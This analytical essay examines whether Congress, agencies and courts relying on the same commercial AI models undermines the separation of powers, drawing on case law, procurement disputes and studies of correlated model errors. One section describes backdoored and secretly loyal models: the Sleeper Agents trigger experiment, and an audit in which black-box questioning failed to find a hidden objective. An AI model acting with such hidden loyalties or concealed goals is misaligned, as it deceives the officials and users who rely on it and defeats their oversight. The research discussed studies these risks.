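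The administration argues that a buyer may specify what it wants, and that some models had put ideology ahead of accuracy. The order cites one that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including America's founders, when users asked for pictures of them. It also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and it lets suppliers comply partly by disclosing how their models work. Congress and the courts would also benefit from such disclosures if they could see them.

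Critics answer that the order itself takes a side. Its only named example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion", and its list of objectionable ideas includes systemic racism and unconscious bias. Democratic senator Edward Markey warned AI companies in July 2025 that the order gave them a financial reason to stop their chatbots from upsetting the administration. Suppliers including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also criticised the principles or other terms in a draft GSA contract clause, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

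The order covers only what agencies buy, so it would affect advice to Congress and the courts only if suppliers changed the models they sell to everyone. If they did, a committee aide in the solvent case might ask who drinks from the river and get an answer that doesn't mention that most of them belong to one racial minority. Suppliers have some reason to change the model for everyone, because training a leading model is very expensive and they would rather not train a second one for a single customer. But they can vary a system prompt or a filter cheaply, and Claude Gov shows that a supplier will maintain separate models for an important customer. If a contract requires only a certain tone or more documentation, suppliers seem more likely to make a separate version for agencies.

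Pressure outside the contract could have wider effects than the contract's terms. Anthropic told the California court that the measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. A company that fears such treatment has a reason to please the administration in every version of its model, even if no rule requires it. Researchers could check for this by asking successive commercial versions the same political and legal questions, although they could not tell from a change in the answers alone why the supplier made it.

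### One edit, every user

Changing a system prompt is much faster than retraining a model. The software places the prompt ahead of each user's question, so an edit can affect every later answer. In May 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. It said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its normal review. xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

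The edit affected the bot on X, but not necessarily every product built on Grok. Whoever made it did not need to retrain the model or persuade any users. Agencies now have access to Grok because the GSA agreed in September 2025 to offer it to them for 42 cents.

People noticed the change within hours because it was so clumsy. Suppose the instruction had instead been to mention exemptions in environmental statutes only when the user asks about them. The agency's lawyer, the committee aide and the judge's clerk would each have received a sensible summary of the solvent statute that left out the exemption for small factories, and none of them would have seen anything strange to complain about. Publishing the prompt would help, but only if somebody reads it and the published text is the one in use.

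Customers can add instructions too. The House has a filter on political criticism in Copilot, which it can lift itself. The danger to the separation of powers arises when the executive, or a supplier under pressure from it, can change the instructions that govern another branch's answers.

### Loyalties hidden in training

A tendency that comes from training may be much harder to find than an instruction in a system prompt, which is at least written down. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn about AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution or the law but advance the interests of a person or small group. A company's leaders, a head of state or a skilled hacker might insert such a loyalty. *AI-Enabled Coups* also warns that AI systems which help to build their successors could pass the loyalty on, so that one act of tampering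 would spread to later models.

Their main concern is that somebody could use such systems to seize power, for example through AI-controlled military forces. A disloyal advisor could help someone do this less visibly, by giving good answers for years and then leaving out one provision when a committee investigated a person it was protecting.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found the goal with access to the model's inner workings and training data. The fourth team could only question the model, and did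 not find it. A committee that buys a chatbot can also only question it, and probably has less expertise than that team.

In both experiments, the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, and neither behaviour was a lasting loyalty to a person. A loyalty that covers its beneficiary's interests across many subjects, survives repeated updates and goes undetected under careful inspection is still a projection. The closest public example from a product is much less sinister. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had inferred that it should match the company's views, and changed the prompt. Users could see the searches, and by xAI's account the behaviour was unintended. But it showed that a model can favour its owner without anyone telling it to.

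The executive has itself argued that suppliers might secretly tamper with models. Pentagon officials first said that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. After the company showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once it was running on Pentagon systems, they dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might covertly alter the next version before delivering it. The district court found no basis for believing it would, and noted that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before use. The court also recorded that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That helped Anthropic's case, but it should not reassure Congress or the courts, because it means that whatever risk exists comes with every supplier. The experiment with the four teams suggests that testing from the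 outside may also miss a well-hidden objective.

### Who can read the questions?

A conversation with an AI advisor can reveal more than a search history because it can show what someone plans to do with the information they looked up. If the committee aide asks for every exemption the agency ignored, and then for the hardest questions to put to its lawyer, anyone who reads the exchange can anticipate how the hearing will go. A clerk who asks for the best answer to the factory owner's third argument reveals which argument troubles the judge. This information would be valuable to the executive because the government is a party to a large share of federal cases.

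The record may contain far more than the questions staff ask. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one congressional aide asked Claude whether he had ever pitched a television booker on surveillance law, and it returned a contact. Claude presumably had access to his past correspondence. The aide knew not to enter constituents' data but was unsure what else the rules allowed.

The Senate memo that 404 Media published says that whatever staff share with Copilot stays in Microsoft's secure government cloud, under the same controls as other Senate data, and that Copilot can't search Senate email or shared folders on its own. The memo gives no similar details for ChatGPT or Gemini. It also doesn't explain how long Microsoft keeps the records or what the company would do if a prosecutor demanded them. Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government*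 (2025) promised agencies "complete control over their data" when they use Claude through partners such as Amazon's cloud service. This is the supplier's description of its own product, and the protection depends on the contract.

In 2024 the House banned Microsoft's Copilot because its cybersecurity office feared that the tool would leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved, as GZERO Media's *Congress keeps it old school* reported. Microsoft responded by promising a more secure version for governments. But a ban on official use can push staff towards free or personal accounts, which usually have weaker protections. In May 2025 a judge hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve users' chats, including deleted ones. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version now available to Senate staff, but covered ordinary personal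 accounts until September.

The executive has obtained Congress's records from outside companies. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2024 that investigators looking for leaks had demanded phone and email records of two members of Congress and 43 staffers. They sought records of who contacted whom, not the content of messages, and often had court orders that barred the companies from telling the people concerned. When the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the CIA's treatment of detainees, it did much of its work on a computer network that the CIA had provided. In 2014 the agency's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly gained access to the committee's part of that network.

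The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause gives members of Congress some protection. It says that nobody may question them "in any other Place" about their legislative speech, and the Supreme Court has extended this to aides who help with legislative work. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit held that the FBI had violated the clause by searching a congressman's office in a way that let agents read legislative papers. The protection is easier to assert when agents search an office, because the member knows about the search. If a supplier hands over chat records under a gag order, the member may learn of it too late to object. Courts have disagreed about whether the clause prevents investigators from seeing legislative material at all, or only from using it against the member.

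Judges rely more on custom to keep their drafts and discussions private, so that they can test arguments and change their minds before anyone outside the court reacts. An AI supplier's records could expose that process even if nobody leaked a draft. The risk is hardest to manage when a judge has to rule on the supplier. If a judge's clerks had used Claude to research Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, they would have been sending questions about the case to a product made by one of the parties.

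People may also change what they ask if they think somebody is watching. Jonathon Penney, in "Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use" (2016), found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programmes in June 2013. An aide who expects the agency to see a question may similarly choose a safer one, which could weaken the committee's oversight even if the agency never reads the records.

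The executive branch has the strongest known protections for its queries. On Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not see users' questions to Claude, and its monitoring tool recorded only risk scores, which the company could not access either. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. A committee aide with a personal subscription may therefore reveal more to Anthropic than the military officials the committee is investigating.

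## Does constitutional law require each branch to judge for itself?

Suppose the factory owner in the solvent case learned that the agency and the judge's clerk had asked the same model about the statute. The owner's lawyers would probably turn first to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, fishing businesses challenged a federal rule that made vessel owners pay for the observers they had to carry. Two appeals courts upheld the rule under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that courts must exercise independent judgement on whether an agency has acted within its statutory authority.

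The ruling rests on a statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". The Court treated Article III of the Constitution, which creates the judicial power, as background to that requirement. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in a separate opinion that *Chevron* also violated the separation of powers, but the majority didn't need to decide that. Congress may therefore have some room to loosen the courts' duty to decide legal questions themselves.

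The duty also covers only questions of law. Under the same Act, courts review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices deferentially. The judge may largely accept the agency's estimate of how much solvent it takes to harm the river, but must decide independently whether the statute exempts small factories.

### One statute, one model, two readers

The agency's staff first ask the model to summarize the statute and draft the rule. This doesn't breach a duty of independent judgement, because that duty falls on courts. But the agency does owe "reasoned decisionmaking", and a rule that overlooks an exemption may fail that test whether a person or a model overlooked it.

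A judge probably doesn't breach the duty of independent judgment if a clerk asks the same AI model the agency used what the statute provides. Judges have always relied on other people's research, and *Loper Bright* allows them to seek help from the agency's interpretation. If a judge may read the agency's brief, it is hard to see why the judge may not read a memo that matches it.

A judge reading an agency's brief knows whose view it is. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), which *Loper Bright* left in place, the weight of an agency's view depends on how thorough and well reasoned it is and whether the agency has been consistent. A judge can't apply those tests if the view comes through a shared AI model without attribution. The judge may even take the model's agreement with the agency as independent confirmation. Suppose the judge starts with no opinion on a yes-or-no question, and the agency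 and the model are each right 80% of the time. If they reached their answers separately, their agreement makes the answer about 94% likely to be right, since the odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1. If the agency got its answer from the model, the figure stays at 80%.

Whether a judge meets the duty depends on how the judge uses the clerk's memo. A judge who reads the whole statute and both sides' briefs, and then agrees with the memo, has met the duty even if the conclusion is wrong. A judge who asks the model which side should win and signs its answer has not met it. The judge in the solvent case is somewhere in between. This judge looks up every section the memo cites and thinks hard about each one, but the memo does not cite the amendment. The judge has exercised independent judgement, but only on the material the model included in the memo.

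### Who decided, or whether the check works

Lawyers disagree about cases like this partly because they read the separation of powers in two ways. Formalists ask which officer holds a power and whether that officer exercised it. On their view, officers may take advice from anywhere as long as they make the decision themselves. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock traders complained that the secretary of agriculture had set their maximum charges without hearing or reading any of the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but it also allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence first.

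A formalist would therefore pass the judge who checked every section in the memo and fail a judge who signed it without reading it. The agency's use of the same model would make no difference. The rule's great strength is that judges can tell whether they are obeying it, but a very minimal act of deciding may satisfy it.

Functionalists ask whether each branch can still do its job. They may find the careful judge's review inadequate because it was unlikely to catch what the agency had missed. They could also reach the opposite result, since a court without AI may be too overwhelmed to check the agency at all. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* quotes Justice John Paul Stevens's admission while the Court was deliberating on *Chevron*: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A judge who can follow a technical record with a model's help may depend on the agency less than Stevens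 did, even if the agency uses the same model.

The functionalist test is closer to the purpose of checks, but it is much harder to apply. Under this test, a shared advisor could be acceptable in an overloaded court but not in a careful one, and a judge would need error rates that nobody has measured to tell which kind of court theirs is.

Neither reading gives Congress a comparable duty. Members may vote for bills they have not read, on anyone's advice. Under *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), once the leaders of both chambers have signed a bill, courts accept without further inquiry that Congress passed it. The president may also sign or veto a bill on any advice, and the Constitution expressly allows presidents to demand written opinions from department heads. Of the three offices in the solvent case, only the court has a clear legal duty to reach its own view of the statute.

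### How far the precedents reach

In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a shared source of judgement for nearly every federal sentence, the US Sentencing Commission. Congress had created the Commission in 1984 because judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. It placed the Commission in the judicial branch and required at least three of its seven voting members to be federal judges. The president appointed the members with the Senate's consent and could remove them for good cause. John Mistretta, a criminal defendant, argued that Congress had delegated too much power and violated the separation of powers. The Court rejected both arguments by eight votes to one. It relied partly on Madison's view that the branches may share in one another's work, and found that the arrangement neither undermined the judiciary's integrity nor let one branch seize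 another's powers.

*Mistretta* makes it hard to argue that the Constitution forbids judges to draw on a common source, or one that the other branches helped create. But the Commission publishes its guidelines and invites comments on them, and Congress can reject them before they take effect. A defendant's lawyer can read the relevant guideline and argue against it, while the factory owner's lawyers may never learn that the clerk's memo exists. Congress also authorized the Commission to guide judges, but no statute gives a commercial model any role in interpreting the solvent law.

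Later sentencing cases offer a more useful comparison. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Court made the guidelines advisory. In *Nelson v. United States* (2009), it held that a trial judge may not presume that a sentence within the guidelines is reasonable. Judges must still calculate the recommended range, but then they must decide for themselves. A court could treat an AI advisor the same way, considering its answer without presuming it correct. *Booker* and *Nelson* do not require this, however, because they rest on the sentencing statute and the right to a jury trial.

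*Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977) is the main functionalist precedent. After Richard Nixon resigned, Congress ordered the General Services Administration to take custody of about 42 million pages of his papers and 880 tapes. Government archivists would sort them and return the private ones. Nixon argued that this violated the separation of powers. The Court asked how far the law "prevents the Executive Branch from accomplishing its constitutionally assigned functions", and whether an overriding need justified any disruption. It upheld the law 7–2, partly because the papers stayed within the executive branch.

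This test applies when one branch interferes with another, and no branch has interfered when a judge freely chooses a chatbot. The test would fit better if the executive cut off a model that Congress depended on, or rewrote the instructions of a model used by the courts. Even then, "prevents" is a strict standard. Losing the chance to buy Claude for $1 did not prevent Congress from doing anything. A secret instruction that made a court's model favour agencies would be a much stronger case.

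Of the existing legal rules, the limits on special masters most closely address the worry that a judge has let someone else do the thinking. A special master is a person, often a lawyer, whom a court appoints to handle part of a case. In *Kimberly v. Arms* (1889), the Supreme Court held that a court may not, without the parties' consent, "abdicate its duty to determine by its own judgment" the dispute before it. In *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), the Court ruled five to four that neither a crowded calendar nor the complexity of two antitrust cases justified a trial judge's decision to send them to a master. The Court would probably also reject these justifications from a judge who let an AI model decide a case to save time.

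Short of that, the Court has been more permissive. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), a judge accepted a magistrate judge's opinion about which witnesses were telling the truth without hearing them himself. The Court allowed this because the judge kept the final decision. Most uses of AI for research are easier to defend than that judge's reliance on the magistrate judge.

The analogy with masters is weakest on openness. Under the federal rules, a court must notify the parties before appointing a master, the master must disclose conflicts of interest, and the judge must decide afresh any legal point a party objects to. None of these requirements applies when a clerk asks a model a question. The Code of Conduct for US judges lets them consult their own staff freely, but before taking written advice from an outside legal expert, they must name the expert to the parties and let them respond.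 The Code's drafters had people in mind, and an AI advisor shares features with a clerk, an outside expert and a legal database. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for judges, warns that they risk relying on outside information the parties have had no chance to rebut. If courts classed the model as an outside expert, the factory owner's lawyers would see its advice and could point out the missing amendment.

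### What judges' own guidance asks of them

The federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025. It has not published the text, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it in a letter to Senator Grassley. Under the guidance, judges should be wary of delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, and should use extreme caution on new legal questions. Users should independently verify everything AI produces, remain accountable for the work, and consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. The Administrative Office calls these points general suggestions and temporary guideposts, so a judge who ignores them probably breaks no binding rule.

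The guidance follows the formalist reading, since it protects the judge's decision and leaves the advice mostly unrestricted. It would do little in the solvent case, because the clerk could verify every sentence in the model's summary and still miss the amendment it left out. "Independently" is also ambiguous, since it may not rule out a second query to the same model.

No successor had replaced the guidance by September 2026. Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the judiciary's 24-member AI task force, said then that the task force had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations. He said it might present further work over the next year. These figures come from InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2026), which sets policy for the federal courts, reported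 in March that one of its committees was still considering whether to enable generative AI in the courts' legal research products. Many judges had used Westlaw's AI tools by then.

Judge Xavier Rodriguez explained in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the 94 federal districts sets its own AI policy. Thomsen, in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, reports that 61.1% of the surveyed judges had not been offered AI training or did not know whether they had. Almost three quarters of those offered training attended, so the shortage seems to be due more to a lack of offers than to a lack of interest.

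### Delegation or assistance?

A ban on delegating core functions helps only if judges can tell when they have delegated one. In *Automation as Delegation of Power*, Carnat argues that judges can delegate a core function without any formal act. Carnat builds on a 2008 article by the law professor Danielle Citron, who held that when officials automate a programme, the software in effect makes rules that nobody authorized it to make. Carnat extends this argument to judges who use generative AI. Older systems sorted data by fixed criteria, whereas a language model can take on research and reasoning. Its fluent answers encourage people to credit it with expertise, so they may trust errors that sound authoritative. Judges would still sign every decision, but they risk becoming "mere validators" of what the system recommends.

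Carnat attributes the problem more to how people divide responsibility than to the AI system's autonomy. A judge who delegates a task to AI remains responsible for it but may be unable to explain the result, and the developers who shaped that result are not accountable in court. Under EU law, this threatens judges' independence, their duty to give reasons and the right to an effective remedy. Carnat also draws on the *Meroni* doctrine, from a 1958 European Court of Justice judgment, which limits how far EU institutions can delegate discretionary powers to other bodies. By this reasoning, an institution that may not formally give away a power should not be able to lose it through habit either.

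Supporters of judicial AI reply that it only assists judges. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* describes it as a potentially valuable aid and judges as solely responsible for their decisions. The local courts of Washington, D.C., have a similar policy, described in *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026), which bars judges from delegating decisions to AI but lets AI support them. Past practice supports this view, since clerks have long drafted opinions and lawyers rarely claim that a judge who adopts a clerk's draft has delegated public power. Influence alone does not amount to delegation, because a textbook can also persuade a judge without exercising judicial power.

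The evidence from actual use fits neither side completely. Carnat cites a study of judges in Shenzhen who decided the outcome first, had a language model generate reasons for it, and then revised those reasons. The judges still made the decision themselves, as the assistance view requires. But writing out reasons is one way judges discover that their first view was wrong, and a model that can justify either outcome removes much of that test. The Pakistani judges used JudgeGPT mostly for information, but sometimes for substantive work. Much of the substantive work can fairly be called delegation, but the term is too strong for a request for information unless the judge has no other source, in which case even that request can settle the case.

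### The European rule

The EU has legislated on part of Carnat's concern. Its AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to "assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and the law", or in applying the law to a case. This goes further than the American guidance, because it covers research as well as decisions. Suppliers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by guarding against the habit of accepting automated answers. Before using them, courts must assess the effects on fundamental rights.

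Carnat identifies two large gaps. First, a supplier can escape the high-risk category by judging that its system does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only prepares material for a person to assess. No outsider has to confirm this before the system goes on sale. The summary in the solvent case was preparatory in this way, yet it probably decided the outcome. Second, the classification depends on the supplier's intended purpose, so a general chatbot such as ChatGPT may not count as high-risk even when a judge uses it for legal research.

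The Act partly closes the second gap. Anyone who uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can become subject to the supplier's legal duties. An individual judge could hardly meet these duties, so Carnat suggests assigning them to the public authority that introduced the system, such as the ministry of justice. This is practical, but it creates a new problem for the separation of powers. A justice ministry is part of the executive, so it would be managing the risks of a system that judges use to review the executive's own acts. None of the provisions Carnat analyses would stop a ministry and a court from using the same system.

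Courts and suppliers will not have to meet the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them for this category, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Once the duties apply, people harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system will be able to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. That would give European litigants a direct way to learn about a court's reliance on AI, if the system counts as high-risk.

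### Who could sue, and with what proof?

The American litigant's main remedy is an appeal. If the factory owner's lawyers find the missing amendment, they can argue that the judge misread the statute. Appeals courts decide legal questions afresh, so the lawyers need not prove that anyone used AI. If they never find the amendment, they will have little reason to suspect that the judge relied on a model. Proof of reliance would matter most where the judge reached a defensible result through a flawed process, but appeals courts are reluctant to overturn such results.

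Invented material is easier to challenge. On 22 October 2026, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out Judge Wingate's injunction against Mississippi's law on diversity programmes and gave the case to another judge. His orders had cited fabricated parties and quotations and a case that did not exist (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The panel, like anyone with the case file, could check those errors without seeing the clerk's chat history.

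Suing the judge is unlikely to work, because judges have broad immunity for their judicial acts. A court has already applied that immunity to a judge who allegedly relied entirely on AI for an order, according to Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026). A judge could also be disciplined, although the federal system lets a chief judge dismiss complaints that are really about the merits of a decision. Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) describes a bill in New York's legislature that would set disciplinary consequences for state judges who use AI recklessly in their decisions. "Recklessly" could cover a judge who never opened the cases a model cited, but it would be hard to apply to one who checked them all and missed an amendment.

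The factory owner can sue the agency over the rule, but nobody can sue a congressional committee for doing weak research before a hearing. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that individual members of Congress could not sue over a law that they said had reduced their legislative power. A senator who believed that shared AI had weakened congressional oversight probably could not sue either.

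Even a litigant with the right to sue would struggle to prove reliance on a chatbot. When the *Morgan* dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the Court held that lawyers should not have questioned the secretary of agriculture about how he reached his decision, just as they could not question a judge. Courts have since allowed such questions to agency officials where there is strong evidence of bad faith, but using a chatbot in good faith would not qualify. Records requests may turn up an agency's chats, though agencies can withhold much internal advice, and the federal freedom-of-information law does not cover Congress or the courts.

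Similar wording in a ruling and an AI model's answer would do little to show that the judge failed to decide the case. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised judges who copy findings of fact word for word from the winning side's draft, but held that such findings still belong to the court. Resembling a model's answer is surely weaker evidence than copying from a party, and the model may have learned its wording from the same cases the judge read. Copying from a party is visible, though, because the other side has usually seen the draft and can object to it.

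*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and version of each AI system used in an administrative action. The factory owner could then more easily find out which model the agency had used. To show that the judge's reading came from the same model, the owner would still need the clerk's records, and would probably get them only if the judge chose to reveal them. Judges Neals and Wingate explained their staff's use of AI only after a senator asked.

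## Would giving each branch a different AI system make its advice independent?

Advisor diversity is the proposal that different branches use different AI systems. If the agency and the court had to use different models, the factory owner would have less need to know which one the clerk consulted. A law or an agreement between the branches could assign one supplier to the agencies, another to Congress and a third to the courts. A milder version would give the branches different models from the same supplier, or the same model with different instructions.

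In the three-branch model, giving each careful branch its own good advisor instead of a shared one would cut the chance that all three miss the same flaw from 2.25% to 0.34%, if the advisors' mistakes were unrelated. The benefit of the proposal depends on whether different systems make different mistakes.

Engineers in the 1980s tested a similar idea, that critical software would be safer if separate teams wrote several programs for the same task and the programs voted on the output. For "An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming" (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program, then ran each on a million test cases. Most versions almost never failed, but at least two failed together in 1,255 cases, far more than expected if failures were independent, and eight failed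 together in two cases. The students had worked separately, but many made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Language models have more in common than those programs did, because their suppliers train them on many of the same documents.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and on a résumé-rating task. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

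More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different suppliers. On the first leaderboard, a shared supplier raised the rate of matching wrong answers by only about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in both models' accuracy raised it by more than 13. On the second leaderboard, which consisted of openly published models, a shared supplier added nearly seven points and a shared underlying design added almost eight.

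Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the group, the more its members' mistakes overlapped. They also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for those models' accuracy. A court that used one company's model to check a brief written with another's could therefore get approval partly because both models tend to make the same mistakes.

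A higher correlation does not necessarily mean more joint mistakes, because better models also make fewer mistakes in total. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If two models each miss 30% of flaws and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same flaw 15.3% of the time. If two better models each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.6, both miss it only 6.4% of the time. But the second model in the weaker pair catches about half of what the first one misses, while in the stronger pair it catches only 36%. As models improve, then, officials may face fewer shared errors but also find that a second model exposes a smaller proportion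 of the errors that remain.

### What three branches would gain

Repeated answers from the same model vary somewhat, so to see what a change of supplier would achieve, we need to compare them with answers from different models. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, made this comparison with four small models from different developers. They asked about common misconceptions, not future events, although they also used the questions in simulated betting markets. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, made a similar comparison with six models of roughly equal accuracy on hard exam questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) made one for rough numerical estimates. The table converts the correlations from these three papers, and the one Spiro found for forecasts,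 into the effective number of independent judgements that three branches would get.

| Task | Same model asked repeatedly | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (Begin and colleagues) | ρ = 0.68, or 1.3 judgements | ρ = 0.40, or 1.7 judgements |
| Hard exam questions (Chen) | ρ = 0.80, or 1.2 judgements | ρ = 0.42, or 1.6 judgements |
| Numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | ρ = 0.91, or 1.1 judgements | ρ = 0.59, or 1.4 judgements |
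| Forecasts (Spiro) | Not measured | ρ = 0.77, or 1.2 judgements |

Using three different models instead of asking one model three times adds the equivalent of between a third and a half of one independent judgement. Three human forecasters, with a typical correlation of 0.2, are equivalent to about 2.1 independent judgements. None of these tasks involves reviewing a government act, and the correlations are not strictly comparable because some measure whether two answers were both wrong, while others measure the size and direction of their errors. The figures also describe only the advisors. Branches that follow their advisors only half the time would be more independent than the advisors themselves.

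We can add the correlations to the three-branch model by assuming that the three advisors sometimes behave as one and otherwise make unrelated mistakes. With a correlation of 0.4, careful branches with three good advisors would all miss the same flaw about 1.1% of the time. That is half the rate with a shared advisor, but still above the 0.8% with no advisor. With Spiro's 0.77, the rate would be 1.8%. The branches would do better than they did without AI only if the correlation fell below about 0.24.

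Those results depend on how mistakes overlap across all the advisors, as well as on the correlation between each pair. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong. In one arrangement, all three miss the first question, and each misses one of the others alone. In another, each pair of models misses one question together, and all three get the fourth right. In both arrangements, any two models share one mistake, so every pairwise correlation is the same. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first and on none in the second. Chen shows that this can happen with any group of three or more models, and that it matters in practice. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed together on 5.2%, about two and a half times as often as a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted. A government that wanted to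 test advisor diversity should therefore count how often all the branches' advisors miss the same question.

### Hard questions or similar models?

Unrelated models can get the same questions wrong because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 30 of 100 questions wrong. If their mistakes fell at random, both would be wrong on about nine. Now suppose that 50 of the questions are easy, so each model misses a tenth of them, and 50 are hard, so each misses half. Each model still gets 30 wrong, but both will be wrong on about 13, even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. A researcher who expected nine joint mistakes would therefore find excess agreement that is entirely due to the difficulty of the questions.

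Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise this objection against the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues. When they allowed for question difficulty, much of the excess agreement on the first leaderboard disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the Kim study.

However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate how hard each question was from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, questions in it will look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated, and a correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They leave open whether the models on the first leaderboard are unusually alike. The result for the second leaderboard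 is better supported, because its models fall into two clusters that match who built them, and neither overall accuracy nor subject knowledge explains the clusters well.

Kohli partly avoided the circularity by using answers from 100 people per question and treating questions on which they disagreed as harder. In the main test, difficulty measured this way explained only about 7% of the gap between the nine-model panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved, or 13.5% with a finer measure. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. A question can still be hard for models and easy for people, so these results don't settle why the models made errors together.

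A flawed rule gets past three models whether they miss the flaw because it is hard to spot or because they are alike, so the objection does not change the raw overlap in their errors. It matters more for the choice of remedy. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that separately written programs tend to fail together whenever some inputs are harder than others. If difficulty is the main cause, buying from a different supplier will help less than giving the branch better information or more time.

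### Do the results carry over to law?

In the closest legal test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law without letting them search the internet. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. This figure may overstate the overlap. Manrique and colleagues don't report the rate expected by chance, and if the figure is the share of those models that chose the most popular wrong answer, a question that only one model missed would score 100%.

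A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that taking the majority answer from several models does not help. But when each branch has a veto, only one needs to notice a flaw, and for all but five questions, at least one model was right. Diversity looks much more useful on that measure. However, three branches using one model each would have fewer chances to get a right answer than the 15 models tested, and an official would still have to recognize which answer to trust.

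Multiple-choice tests also make joint failures look rarer than they are, because one of many models may guess correctly. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without a list of options. With the options, the models never all missed the same question. When they had to write their own answers, which a panel of five language models graded, they all failed on ten questions. Reviewing a rule is more like writing an answer, because the committee aide has no list of things the agency might have overlooked.

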